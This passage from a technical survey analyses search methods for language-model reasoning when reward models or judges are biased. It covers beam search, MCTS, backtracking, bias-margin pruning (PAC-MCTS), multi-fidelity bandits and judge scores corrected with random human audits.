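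| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero style | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

At the large budget (16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem on GSM8K), the older rule lost accuracy while ReSCALE kept improving. In a separate test on GSM8K, replacing halving with the older rule lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 55.4%. Removing ReSCALE's other change, a random term that varies which options enter the first round, lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

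This result is compatible with that of Yu and colleagues because the two searches prune using different evidence. Beam search ranks each partial response by a single score. ReSCALE first explores what follows each option and averages the resulting scores, so a single misleading score carries less weight. Guaranteed visits help when an option's continuations turn out better than the option first looked.

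Additional visits don't help when the scorer also underrates the continuations. ReSCALE ranks options by adding the logarithm of the model's probability, the random term and at least 50 times the average value. A lead of 0.1 in value therefore outweighs a 148-fold difference in probability, whether the lead comes from quality or bias. Zhong and colleagues also found that the average scores in MCTS changed very little as visits accumulated. Averages of many scores naturally move slowly, but this finding suggests that more visits often leave the ranking unchanged.

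The baselines differ too. Ugadiarov and colleagues compared two forms of tree search by the accuracy of the final answer. They also included best-of-32, which scored 53.4% on GSM8K but used only 3,500 tokens, about a fifth of the large budget, so it is unclear whether ReSCALE would beat repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. Neither study measured the scorer's bias directly, for instance by comparing average scores with the true success rates of the same partial solutions. Both used models with about 7 billion parameters.

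### Scores that are exact and still mislead

Beam search can fail even if the scorer makes no errors. Scorers trained on outcomes estimate the average result of continuing a response, but a search returns one of the best results. Suppose opening A always leads to a response worth 0.3, while opening B leads to a perfect response 20% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. The exact averages are 0.3 and 0.2, so a beam of width one drops B. Yet 20 completions of B would include a perfect response 99% of the time.

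Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, construct a harder case in which beam search needs a width that grows exponentially with response length. Choosing steps at random in proportion to their exact values works much better on this problem, though beam search does better on other problems.

Small scoring errors can also accumulate when a search chooses many steps in a row. In one example, the model writes a string of letters, and any string without a "c" is correct. The scorer is exact except that it overrates strings ending in "a" by 10%. A method that picks each letter in proportion to its score then writes "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hardly noticeable in a string of 100 letters, but in a string of 10,000 it amounts to 238 extra "a"s, almost five standard deviations, so the method practically never produces a typical correct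 string. All its answers in this example are still correct, but the same drift could lead a long solution away from sound approaches.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the loss of one beam-search algorithm. The bound grows with the problem's difficulty and the reward model's error. The proof uses problems whose good and bad openings are nearly indistinguishable. Early pruning cannot reliably remove all the bad ones, so the final choice depends on the reward model's imperfect scores.

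### Backtracking

A search can undo earlier choices, whereas Qian's PAC-MCTS requires a larger lead before each cut. Rohatgi and colleagues show why undoing choices may help when the scorer always evaluates a step one step late. Its score doesn't help choose the next step, but it does show whether the previous step was a mistake.

Their algorithm, VGB, moves through the tree at random. From a partial response, it can do one of two things:

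- add a next step, with weight equal to the model's probability of that step times the score of the longer response
- remove the last step, with weight equal to the score of the current response

At each step, the search stays where it is half of the time, for technical reasons, and otherwise moves forward or back. Suppose the current response scores 0.6 and its continuations also average 0.6. The next move is then equally likely to go forward or back. If the scorer has overrated the current response and its continuations average only 0.2, the next move goes back with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, so the inflated score that led the search into the branch also makes it more likely to back out.

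If the scorer overrates the continuations just as much, the chance of backtracking returns to 50% and the search may continue until the response is finished. VGB then depends on the score of the finished response. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if this final score is exact and every partial score is within a constant factor of the correct value, VGB produces finished responses with almost exactly the intended probabilities. The errors don't accumulate as responses get longer. The number of moves for a response of H steps grows roughly as H³, or H² with a refinement, compared with H for a method that never backtracks.

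Without an exact final score, no method in this setting can guarantee the intended probabilities. But if the errors are small on average over good responses, VGB is still guaranteed to give most good responses a reasonable chance of appearing. A designer can then run it repeatedly and use a trusted check to pick a correct response.

Requiring scores to be within a constant factor of the correct values is stricter than bounding their bias by L. Suppose only one string of 40 zeros and ones is correct. After 20 digits, the right opening has a correct value of about one in a million, because a random completion would succeed that rarely. A scorer that rates every opening of up to 20 digits at zero has an error of at most one in a million, yet it gives no guidance for the first half of the string, so finding the right opening would take about a million attempts. An L small enough for comparing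 finished answers can therefore be much too large for comparing partial ones.

A small mean squared error in the partial scores isn't enough either. Huang, Block and colleagues derive their guarantee for complete responses from a small average error. For responses built in many steps, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method can obtain a comparable guarantee from the partial scores alone, because the errors may be concentrated on openings that the model rarely writes but the search needs.

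VGB matched the intended distribution better than step-by-step selection on several small tasks. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, for example, the error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with step-by-step selection. The improvement usually required more compute, and none of the tasks resembled writing a long mathematical solution. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the approach to image generation and robot planning, again with an exact reward for the finished sample.

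### Tests on stronger models

*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested backtracking on longer problems. Its method, width-limited tree search (WLTS), caps the number of partial responses at each depth so that the search can't use its whole budget on first steps. The search can return to earlier partial responses as long as the cap leaves room.

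The method adds two rules to the basic search. When the search completes a response, it deletes the other partial responses that begin the same way, which makes room for ones that begin differently. It also stops once two completed responses give the same answer.

The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy and generated tokens per problem (in thousands), averaged over coding problems, logic puzzles and two years of AIME (a mathematics competition). The model judged its own steps, and accuracy refers to the method's final choice.

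| Method | Low budget | Medium budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 37.3% (9) | 38.3% (17) | 38.8% (36) |
| Beam search | 39.5% (10) | 41.3% (21) | 40.7% (48) |
| MCTS | 38.7% (33) | 41.0% (65) | 41.2% (115) |
| WLTS | 38.3% (6) | 42.5% (13) | 45.7% (30) |

Beam search stopped improving at the high budget, which is consistent with its surviving candidates having become too similar. It still beat best-of-N at similar token counts. This differs from the result of Yu and colleagues, but here the scorer selected the final answer for both methods, so a correct solution counted only if the scorer selected it.

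In Xu and colleagues' comparison, variety among openings seems to have contributed more to the gains of WLTS than backtracking within the width limit, which they consider the main cause. Without the deletion of familiar openings or the stopping rule, WLTS scored 41.7% with 20,900 tokens, and beam search scored 41.3% with 20,800. Deleting familiar openings raised accuracy to 44.9% but doubled the tokens. Adding the stopping rule raised accuracy to 45.7% and cut the tokens to 29,700.

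They also report that 59 of 60 successful runs on the 2024 AIME backtracked at least once, and that 10 of them first reached a wrong final answer. Those 10 runs recovered from a mistake, but the figure of 59 is less informative because a tree search backtracks routinely and the unsuccessful runs may have done so just as often.

Changing the scorer had a larger effect than changing the search. With Llama-3.1-8B on a different set of problems, Xu and colleagues replaced a specialized reward model with the language model's own judgments. Average accuracy fell from 54.3% to 40.2% for best-of-N, from 56.9% to 42.5% for beam search and from 62.4% to 45.1% for WLTS. The lead of WLTS over best-of-N shrank from about 8 points to about 5. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends MCTS only when the reward model is at least 90% accurate.

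Search also adds delay that token counts don't measure, because each step has to wait for the previous step's scores. In the tests with the specialized reward model, best-of-N took 1.2 seconds per problem, beam search 2.7, WLTS 8.3 and MCTS 15.6.

In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) compared repeated sampling, ordinary MCTS and their own BG-MCTS, giving each method the same number of output tokens. BG-MCTS explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing promising responses as tokens run out. A reward model chose the final answer. The table shows accuracy on level 5 problems from MATH-500 with 10,000 and 30,000 tokens.

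| Language model | Repeated sampling | MCTS | BG-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% → 45.0% | 33.3% → 43.0% | 39.3% → 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2% → 70.2% | 61.9% → 65.9% | 66.2% → 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.6% → 76.6% | 70.4% → 79.1% | 78.4% → 80.9% |

Ordinary MCTS trailed repeated sampling for the two smaller models at both budgets. With Qwen3-32B it trailed at 10,000 tokens and led by 2.5 points at 30,000. BG-MCTS led in most cases, usually by a small margin. The reward model gave nearly all partial responses a score close to 0 or 1, so it could reject obvious failures but provided little information about which of the remaining responses was best.

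Miyamoto and colleagues had no suitable reward model for physics problems, so they scored each partial solution by finishing it five times and checking the results against the known answer. With 30,000 tokens, MCTS answered 26.1% of the problems correctly with Qwen2.5-7B and 35.6% with Qwen3-32B, while repeated sampling answered 15.0% and 24.2% correctly. These leads of about 11 points are much larger than any on the mathematics problems, as one would expect from a scorer with noise but almost no bias. However, the comparison favors MCTS, because the search used the answer key to decide which solutions to extend, whereas repeated sampling had to choose an answer by majority vote.

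## Pruning only when the score gap exceeds a bias margin

Backtracking lets a search recover after it prunes a candidate it should have kept. A designer can also prevent some of these mistakes by pruning a candidate only when its score trails by more than bias could explain. This requires a bound L on the bias, which has to come from a calibration set.

Suppose first that every candidate has had enough ratings to make noise negligible, and that A leads B by a proxy gap g. In the worst case the scorer overrates A by L and underrates B by L, so

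true lead of A over B ≥ g − 2L

If g is more than 2L, A really is better. If g is 2L or less, some pair of biases within the bound would make B at least as good, so no rule that uses only the scores and L can safely drop B. The margin rule follows directly:

drop a candidate if its average trails the leader's by more than 2L

Bias can also shrink a real lead of Δ to a proxy gap of Δ − 2L, which is sure to exceed the margin of 2L only if Δ is more than 4L. There are then three regimes:

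| True gap Δ | Which candidate scores higher | What happens to the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4L | The better one | The rule always drops it, given enough ratings |
| Between 2L and 4L | The better one | The rule drops it only if the biases leave a proxy gap above 2L |
| 2L or less | Possibly the worse one | The rule may keep both, but never drops the better one |

In the middle regime, the candidate with the highest proxy score is the right choice, but the designer can't confirm this from the scores. This is because the designer sees g but not Δ, and a small g could come from either of the lower two rows.

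In the mixed pool with L = 0.04, the six weak candidates have gaps of 0.30, well above 4L = 0.16, so the rule removes all of them. The close rival has a gap of 0.10, which is in the middle regime. The best candidate's proxy lead over this rival could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18, and the rule drops the rival only if that lead is above 0.08.

### When the margin changes the answer

Without noise, the candidate with the highest proxy score survives pruning at any margin. A system that returns the highest scorer at the end therefore gives the same answer with a margin of 2L as with no margin. In World 1, A trails B by 0.03 and L is 0.08, so the rule keeps A, but the system still returns B.

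The margin matters if something other than the pruning scores, such as a test suite, decides among the survivors. It also matters if the scores will change, as they do for unfinished candidates. When the scores are very noisy, a wider margin makes it less likely that a few unlucky ratings eliminate the best candidate.

### Adding noise

*PAC-MCTS* (Qian, 2026) combines the margin with an allowance for noise. It assumes that each evaluation's expected score, given everything observed before it, is within L of true quality, so the bias can change between evaluations as long as it stays within that bound. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

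After n evaluations, a candidate's confidence radius is

u(n) = σ·√( 2·ln(π²n²M/(3δ)) / n ) + L

where M is the number of candidates still in the running. The first term does the same job as rₜ in successive elimination and shrinks as n grows, while L stays. The rule drops candidate i if

(average of i) + u(nᵢ) < (leader's average) − u(n of the leader) − ε

Suppose that both candidates have had n evaluations and that the best candidate's average is as low, and the rival's as high, as the radius allows. This shrinks the gap between their averages by two radii, and the rule requires the remaining gap to exceed two more. The rival is therefore certain to be removed once four times the noise term is less than Δ − 4L − ε. Since the noise term shrinks roughly as 1/√n, the number of evaluations needed grows as 1/(Δ − 4L)², apart from a logarithmic factor. If the two candidates have had different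 numbers of evaluations, the smaller number determines when removal is certain, which matters in tree search because visits are so uneven.

The lower bound comes from comparing two possible worlds. In one, a rival is worse than the best candidate by Δ and the scorer overrates it by L. In the other, the rival is slightly better than the best candidate and the scorer underrates it by L. The rival's true quality differs by a little more than Δ between the worlds, but its expected score differs by only about Δ − 2L, so telling them apart takes on the order of 1/(Δ − 2L)² evaluations.

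The table shows both bounds for Δ = 0.5, relative to a scorer without bias. The third column gives the solution to the removal condition for eight candidates with σ = 0.2, δ = 5% and ε = 0.

| L | Upper bound, relative | Evaluations of each candidate that guarantee removal | Lower bound, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 77 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 246 | 1.6 |
| 0.10 | 25 | about 2,840 | 2.8 |
| 0.125 | no limit | none | 4 |
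| 0.20 | no limit | none | 25 |

Between L = 0 and L = 0.10, the evaluations in the third column rise 37-fold, compared with 25-fold in the second column, because the logarithm also grows. If the reward model is deterministic, the designer can score each finished response once and drop any that scores more than 2L below the highest score.

PAC-MCTS uses the rule inside a tree search:

1. Evaluate the partial responses that are still live and update their averages.
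2. Compute each one's radius from its number of evaluations and the current number of live responses.
3. Drop those that the rule excludes.
4. Take the one with the highest average plus radius and replace it with several continuations.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the response with the highest average.

The guarantee covers one set of competing responses at a time. A search that makes 30 pruning decisions, each with δ = 5%, could lose the best path far more than 5% of the time. A designer who wants 5% overall should divide δ by the number of pruning decisions.

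### What the bounds imply between 2L and 4L

Qian writes that when the gap is below 4L, even an infinite budget can't make up for the bias. The lower bound shows this only for gaps of 2L or less. With Δ = 0.5 and L = 0.2, for example, the rule may never drop the worse of two candidates, but the better one still leads by at least 0.1 in expected score. If σ = 0.2, rating each candidate 64 times and returning the one with the higher average picks the better candidate at least 99.8% of the time.

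One of Qian's own simulations also contradicts the claim. It has a gap of 3.5, a bias bound L of 1.2 and noise of 2.0, so the gap is above 2L = 2.4 but below 4L = 4.8. The rate of correct selection rose from 25.3% with 50 evaluations to 71.3% with 150 and 88.0% with 250.

Qian makes a similar slip in the test of three simulated scorers with a gap of 4. The scorer with L = 1.5 is described as meeting the condition Δ > 4L, but 4L is 6. That scorer belongs in the middle regime, where its 76% success rate is unsurprising.

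One version of the paper also has "Tight Sample Complexity Bounds" in its title. Bounds are normally called tight when they agree up to a constant factor, but these differ ninefold at L = 0.10 in the table, and their ratio grows without limit as L approaches 0.125. They also apply to different tasks, since the upper bound is for certifying that a candidate is worse and the lower bound is for picking the best one.

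A later version corrects most of this. In the range between 2L and 4L, it describes identification as "not ruled out" but deletion as "not certified". The earlier guarantee that the returned candidate is within 4L + ε of the best now holds only once the remaining noise is small enough.

### Simulations

One of Qian's simulations has 50 candidates, a gap of 0.25 and 1,500 evaluations. At L = 0.40Δ, PAC-MCTS selected the best candidate 98% of the time, compared with 42% for a method that ignores bias. As L increased, the share of candidates that PAC-MCTS pruned fell from 99.1% to 8.9%.

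At L = 0.40Δ, the gap is in the middle regime, so the rule isn't guaranteed to remove any candidates. The margin seems to have helped mainly by preventing premature cuts, but it did so by giving up most of the pruning that was supposed to save compute.

The 99.1% is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Divided evenly, 1,500 evaluations give each candidate 30, which makes the noise term alone about 0.3. The rule would then drop a candidate only if two averages differed by more than 0.6, but the true gap is 0.25. The experiment must have used narrower intervals than the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its results.

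In another simulation, with 30 actions and a gap of 0.1, PAC-MCTS did best when L was between 0.1 and 0.2. At those values 2L is at least twice the gap, and worst-case biases would have put the best action behind its rivals. The simulated biases were presumably milder, which is encouraging for practice but doesn't confirm the theory, as Qian suggests.

A cleaner test appears in the later version. It has 20 candidates, a gap of 1 and noise of 0.2, and the scorer always underrates the best candidate by L and overrates the others by L. After 5,000 evaluations of each candidate, the results were:

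| L as a share of Δ | Worse candidates pruned | Best candidate selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.24 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 100% |

Pruning stops at L = Δ/4, as expected from the 4L condition, but selection still works. With only 200 evaluations per candidate, the pruning rate had already fallen from 94% at L = 0.20Δ to less than 1% at 0.22Δ. The rule did not drop the best candidate in any of the 10,000 trials per setting.

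### Tests with language models

L is unknown for real scorers. Qian tested PAC-MCTS on Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The algorithm used the spread of the scores to adjust L during the search, within limits that Qian chose. Qian reports up to 78% fewer model calls than other pruning methods.

Setting L from the spread of the scores can fail badly, because scores that are close together can still have a large bias. In one ALFWorld task, DeepSeek-R1 gave 20 points out of 100 to walking to the fridge, which looked like the goal, and 0 to walking to the table, which had to come first. Because the scores were close together, the algorithm set L to only 8.88. The 20-point gap exceeded the margin of 2L, or 17.76, so the search dropped the only correct path after five model calls.

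Qian fixed this by raising the minimum L to 30 for such tasks. On Blocksworld, where DeepSeek-R1 scored in steps of 25 points, Qian instead raised the maximum L from 30 to 40. Qian presents the method as needing no task-specific threshold tuning, but tuned these limits to the task after a failure, so the reported savings may be hard to reproduce on new tasks.

Some scoring errors are so large that no value of L is useful. In a harder stacking puzzle, Llama-3-8B gave 100 points to a flawed arrangement and 0 to the moves needed to undo it. The rule keeps a candidate that trails by 100 points only if L is at least 50, but on a 100-point scale, an L that large prevents the rule from pruning anything.

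The later version measures how often a real judge makes such errors. Ministral-3-14B scored eight possible next cities at positions along 24 delivery routes with known shortest tours. At ordinary positions, the correct city ranked 4.64th on average with one score per city and 4.58th with sixteen, where random ranking would give 4.5. Keeping the top four would have dropped the correct city 52% of the time even after sixteen scores, and 64% of the time at positions where it wasn't the nearest city. Another city may sometimes lead to a tour that is nearly as short, so dropping the correct one wouldn't always do much harm. At ordinary positions, repeated scoring reduced the correct city's average shortfall from 16.7 to 9.5 points while barely changing its rank.

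### Calibrating the margin directly

In the later version, Qian no longer tries to set L for real tasks. The new method, PAC-CF, measures the margin itself:

1. Run the search without extra pruning on 60 tasks whose solutions a trusted check can verify.
2. At every choice in a task, find how far the highest-scoring continuation that could still lead to a solution trailed the overall top scorer.
3. Record the largest such shortfall for each task.
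4. Sort the 60 values and use the 58th smallest as the margin.

If a new task resembles the other 60, its shortfall is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 61, so it exceeds the margin with probability at most 3/61, or 4.9%. If it doesn't exceed the margin, at least one workable continuation survives every cut. The margin can be smaller than 2L because it only has to protect one workable path, not necessarily the best one. The guarantee applies only to the choices the original search would have faced, and pruning can lead the search to different ones.

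Across five search methods and three benchmarks (Game24, Blocksworld and a test of tool use), PAC-CF made modest savings, reducing model requests by 6% to 9% and tokens by 7% to 10%, depending on the budget. Performance rose by 1.1 points at the smallest budget and 0.2 at the largest. Excluding ToolTree, a search method that already pruned heavily, performance rose by 0.3 points at the smallest budget and fell by 0.9 at the largest.

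With Ministral-3-14B as the judge on Blocksworld, the margins for four of the five search methods were between 82.5 and 90 points out of 100, and pruning saved no requests at the largest budget. Lowering the target from 95% to 90% cut requests by 22% but reduced success by 7.8 points. For one search method, the lower target shrank the margin from 90 points to 15. With 60 tasks, lowering the target only means using the 55th value instead of the 58th, so three difficult tasks can determine whether the system prunes almost nothing or a lot.

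### An L that is too high or too low

When L is too high, the rule keeps candidates it could have dropped. In the mixed pool, the weak candidates trail by 0.30, so an L of 0.15 stops the rule from dropping any of them, even if the scorer has no bias. The schedule then uses as much compute as uniform allocation. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L of 0.5 prevents all pruning.

When L is too low, the rule can drop the best candidate, as it drops A in World 1 if the designer sets L to 0.01 instead of 0.08. The damage has a limit, though. Once noise is gone, the best surviving candidate falls short of the best original one by less than

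2 × (true bound − chosen L)

because B's false lead had to use up the margin before A could go. In World 1 the limit is 0.14 and the actual loss is 0.10. A somewhat optimistic L therefore does limited harm when all biases are moderate.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If a worthless response scores 1 and L is 0.10, the rule drops every candidate that scores below 0.80, however good it is. The designer can guard against this by dropping a candidate only if several others lead it by more than 2L. In a pool of 128 where each candidate has a 1% chance of getting a falsely high score, more than four get one only about 1% of the time. If five candidates must lead by the full margin, at least one of them almost certainly deserves its high score. This prevents a single worthless response from eliminating the good ones, although it still has the highest score.

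More data doesn't remove the need to choose L. In *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) study a search that combines old, possibly biased measurements with new ones. Even in this setting, they prove an impossibility result for adaptive algorithms that don't know a bound on the bias in advance.

### Margins that vary by candidate

A single bias bound L has to cover the type of candidate the scorer misjudges most, which makes the rule too cautious for the rest. If each candidate i has its own bound Lᵢ, the rule can drop i when its score trails candidate j's by more than Lᵢ + Lⱼ. The rule is certain to drop i if the true gap is more than twice that sum.

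Suppose calibration shows that a judge overrates long responses by between 0 and 0.12, while its errors on short ones are between −0.03 and +0.03. With a single error bound L of 0.12 for all responses, every cut requires a lead of 0.24. Subtracting 0.06 from the scores of long responses reduces their error bound to 0.06, and the bound for short responses is 0.03. The required lead is then 0.06 between two short responses, 0.09 between a long and a short one, and 0.12 between two long ones. These smaller margins allow many more cuts with the same protection, provided the calibration holds for each group.

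When candidates have different bounds, the best one to compare against may be a candidate other than the leader. Suppose the leader averages 0.85 with a bound of 0.15, so its true quality could be as low as 0.70. A second candidate averages 0.80 with a bound of 0.03, so its true quality is at least 0.77. A third averages 0.70 with a bound of 0.03, so its true quality is at most 0.73. We can therefore prune the third candidate by comparing it with the second, but not by comparing it with the leader.

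Unequal bounds would also change how PAC-MCTS explores. It continues the response with the highest average plus radius, and a shared L doesn't affect that choice. Separate bounds would direct more compute to the responses with the least reliable scores, even though further ratings wouldn't reduce their bias. A designer should therefore use separate bounds for pruning but not for choosing which response to continue.

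For unfinished responses, the margin should also cover the envelope γ(t), the largest difference between partial and final scores at length t, so it becomes 2·(L + γ(t)). With L = 0.05 and the envelope from the earlier example, the rule requires a lead of 0.50 at 128 tokens, 0.20 at 512 and 0.10 once the responses are finished. At 128 tokens this removes only candidates far behind the leader, whereas successive halving would drop half the pool.

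## Spending part of the budget on trusted evaluations

A margin makes a biased scorer less likely to eliminate good candidates, but it can leave several that can't be ranked correctly from their scores. A trusted evaluation, such as a human audit, a test suite or a proof checker, can supply the information needed to choose the best of them. It often uses many times as much of the budget as a judge call, so the designer has to decide which candidates to evaluate this way.

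### Choosing between a judge and a trusted check

Bandit theorists call this a multi-fidelity problem, because the designer can measure the same option with several methods that differ in accuracy and in how much of the budget they use. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the designer knows the amount λ of the budget that each method uses and a bound ζ on its bias. The most accurate method has ζ = 0 and defines true quality. The bound ζ serves the same purpose as L, but each method has its own value.

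To rule out a rival, the designer has to show that even its highest plausible quality is below that of the best candidate. The room left for showing this is the effective gap:

effective gap = (true quality of the best candidate) − (rival's mean score + ζ)

The number of measurements grows as one over the square of this gap, so the cost of ruling out the rival is proportional to

λ / (effective gap)²

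The designer should use the method with the lowest value. A method whose effective gap is zero or negative can't rule out the rival, however large the budget.

Suppose a judge uses 1 unit of the budget per call and has a bias bound of 0.1, while a trusted check uses 20 units and has no bias. Suppose also that the judge's scores are correct on average, but the designer knows only the bound.

| True gap | Judge's effective gap | Cost with the judge | Cost with the trusted check |
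|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 25 | 222 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 2,500 | 1,389 |

Both cost columns leave out the same factor, which depends on the error probability the designer accepts. The columns are equal at a gap of about 0.13. When the gap is 0.10 or below, the judge is useless for this purpose even though its scores are right, because the designer can't rule out that they are off by 0.1.

In the mixed pool, the six weak candidates have gaps of 0.30, so the judge can rule them out using 25 units each. The best candidate and its close rival are only 0.10 apart, so each needs 2,000 units of trusted checks. The total is 4,150 units, 22% less than the 5,333 needed to use trusted checks on every candidate. Two of the eight candidates account for 96% of that total.

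These figures for the budget needed to rule out a rival assume that the best candidate's true quality is known. If the designer scored both candidates with the judge, each score could be off by 0.1, so the best candidate would need a lead of more than 0.2. It is therefore worth running some trusted evaluations on the best candidate, even when the judge evaluates all the weak rivals.

The designer doesn't know the gaps beforehand, so an algorithm has to find the right method for each candidate as it runs. Wang and colleagues build on LUCB, which keeps measuring the leader and its closest challenger. They compute an interval from each method, widen it by ζ, and keep the tightest upper and lower limits. One version of their algorithm searches for the method that needs the least total compute to judge each candidate. Another accepts any method whose effective gap, divided by the square root of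 its compute per evaluation, is at least half the best available. This can take up to four times as much compute per candidate.

The rule of minimizing λ/(effective gap)² is only approximately right. *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (Poiani, Degenne and colleagues, 2024) derives a tighter lower bound on the total cost and shows that earlier rules of this kind can waste money. On some problems with two candidates and two methods, the new bound exceeds the earlier one by a factor equal to the ratio of the two prices, which would be 20 here. The paper also proves that with two candidates, using a single method for each is almost always best. The conference version stated this for any number of candidates, but the proof covers only two, and Poiani and colleagues have corrected the claim.

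### Starting with old ratings

A designer may already have thousands of judge ratings, or test results from an earlier version of the system, before buying any trusted evaluations. LUCB-H, the method of Yang and colleagues, combines such data with new measurements. It computes two intervals for every option. One uses only the n new measurements. The other pools them with T old ones and extends on either side of the pooled average by

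√( 2·ln(Kt/δ) / (n + T) ) + V·T/(n + T)

where K is the number of options, t the current round and V a bound on how far the old average can be from the new one in the long run. The first term shrinks as old data are added, and the second allows for their bias. LUCB-H then uses whichever limits are tighter.

For example, suppose there are five options, δ = 1%, the round is 250, and measurements have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 new measurements of an option, the ordinary interval extends 0.48 on either side. Adding 900 old measurements changes that distance to 0.15 + 0.9V, which is smaller if V is below about 0.37.

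How much the old data save depends on the direction of their bias. Yang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, T old measurements of a rival with gap Δ replace

T · max(1 − 4η/Δ, 0)

new ones, where η is V plus the amount by which the old data overrate the rival. Let Δ be 0.4, V be 0.05 and T be 900. If the old data underrate the rival by 0.05, η is zero and they replace 900 new measurements. Accurate old data replace 450. Old data that overrate the rival by 0.05 replace none, but they don't add to the cost either. In simulations with five options, LUCB-H needed far fewer measurements than ordinary LUCB when the old data were helpful and about as many when they were misleading.

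The algorithm can avoid losses from bad data only because the designer supplies the bound V. To prove that some such bound is necessary, Yang and colleagues construct two situations. In one, the old data are accurate and the first of two options is slightly better. In the other, the old data are misleading and the second option is slightly better. Both situations would be equally hard using new measurements alone. But if a method keeps its error probability below δ and uses the old data to finish sooner in the first situation, then for small δ it must take longer in the second than a method that ignores the old data. This holds even if the old dataset is so large that its averages are exact. To benefit from good data, a method has to stop after only a few new measurements, which are too few to show whether the old data are accurate.

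### When the bias has no known limit

*Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not require a bound on the bias. The options it compares are models, prompts or whole service configurations, and each option handles many cases, such as customer support tickets. A judge gives every case a score F, which uses 1 unit of the budget. The designer can then request a human audit Y of the same case, which uses 20 units. An option's true quality is the average Y over all cases.

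Judge scores alone can't identify the best option, because the same scores can fit situations with different best options, as they do in Worlds 1 and 2. (A simulation in the paper, in which judge-only selection never succeeded, is weaker evidence. That judge had the same bias toward every option, which doesn't change their order, so something else must explain the failure.)

The obvious remedy is to audit the cases where the judge seems unsure and compare the options on those. This can also pick the wrong one. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are doubtful:

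| | Correct on easy cases | Correct on doubtful cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Option 2 | 90% | 60% | 84% |

If the designer audits only the doubtful cases, Option 2 looks 10 points better, although it is 2 points worse overall. Auditing more doubtful cases would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Auditing a few of the remaining cases doesn't fix this if the designer then takes a plain average of the audited results. In an example from Ao and colleagues, the designer audits every case with a score above 0.5 and a small share of the rest. With that share at 10%, the plain average ranks the worse of two options higher. The option with a true quality of 0.5 has an audited average of 0.70, while the one with a true quality of 0.625 has an audited average of 0.32.

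### Correcting the judge with random audits

The solution is to choose audits at random with known probabilities and to weight each one accordingly. For each case, let π be the probability of an audit, and let A be 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected score is

Z = F + (A/π)·(Y − F)

We keep the judge's score unless a case is audited. If it is, we divide the error found by the audit probability π and subtract the result from the judge's score. The division makes the correction larger than the error because the audited case also represents similar unaudited cases. For example, if the judge gives 0.9 to a case whose correct score is 0.6 and π is 10%, the corrected score is 0.9 with probability 90% and 0.9 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.1 with probability 10%. The average is 0.81 − 0.21 = 0.6.

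The general proof is as short. The probability π may depend on the case, the judge's score and everything observed earlier, but once these are fixed, a random draw unrelated to Y decides whether the audit happens. The average of A/π is then π/π = 1, so

average of Z = F + 1 × (average of Y − F) = average of Y

Averaging over cases gives the option's true quality, however biased the judge is. The designer has to record each case's audit probability π and keep it above zero, because errors in a type of case that is never audited would remain in the estimate.

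*How good the judge is* affects only the noise. Given F and Y, the corrected score varies around Y with variance (Y − F)²·(1/π − 1). The total variance of one corrected score at a constant audit rate is therefore

Var(Y) + (mean squared error of the judge) × (1/π − 1)

An estimate from the audited cases alone has a corresponding variance of Var(Y)/π, so the judge helps exactly when its mean squared error is below Var(Y). Suppose an option is correct on 80% of 1,000 cases, and 100 of those cases are audited. Without the judge, the standard error is 0.040. A judge with a root-mean-square error of 0.3 reduces it to 0.031, but one with a root-mean-square error of 0.5 raises it to 0.049. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a bias-corrected judge can beat human labels alone, but only if it is accurate enough.

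The designer can avoid this damage from a poor judge by replacing F in the formula with a prediction of Y based on F, fitted to earlier audits. If the judge is uninformative, the fit can give F little or no weight. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the prediction is fixed before the draw that determines the next audit.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with deliberately bad judges. One experiment shifts all the judges' scores upward, another raises the correlation of their errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, and a third makes every judge fail on the same 8% of cases. The intervals remain valid in all three, and the method still needs fewer human labels than the other methods compared.

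### PP-LUCB

Ao and colleagues use the corrected scores in a selection method called PP-LUCB (PP stands for "prediction-powered"). It follows LUCB but compares options by their average corrected scores, and its confidence intervals stay valid however often the designer looks at the results. In each round, the judge scores a new case for both the leader and its closest challenger, and a random draw determines whether each case is audited.

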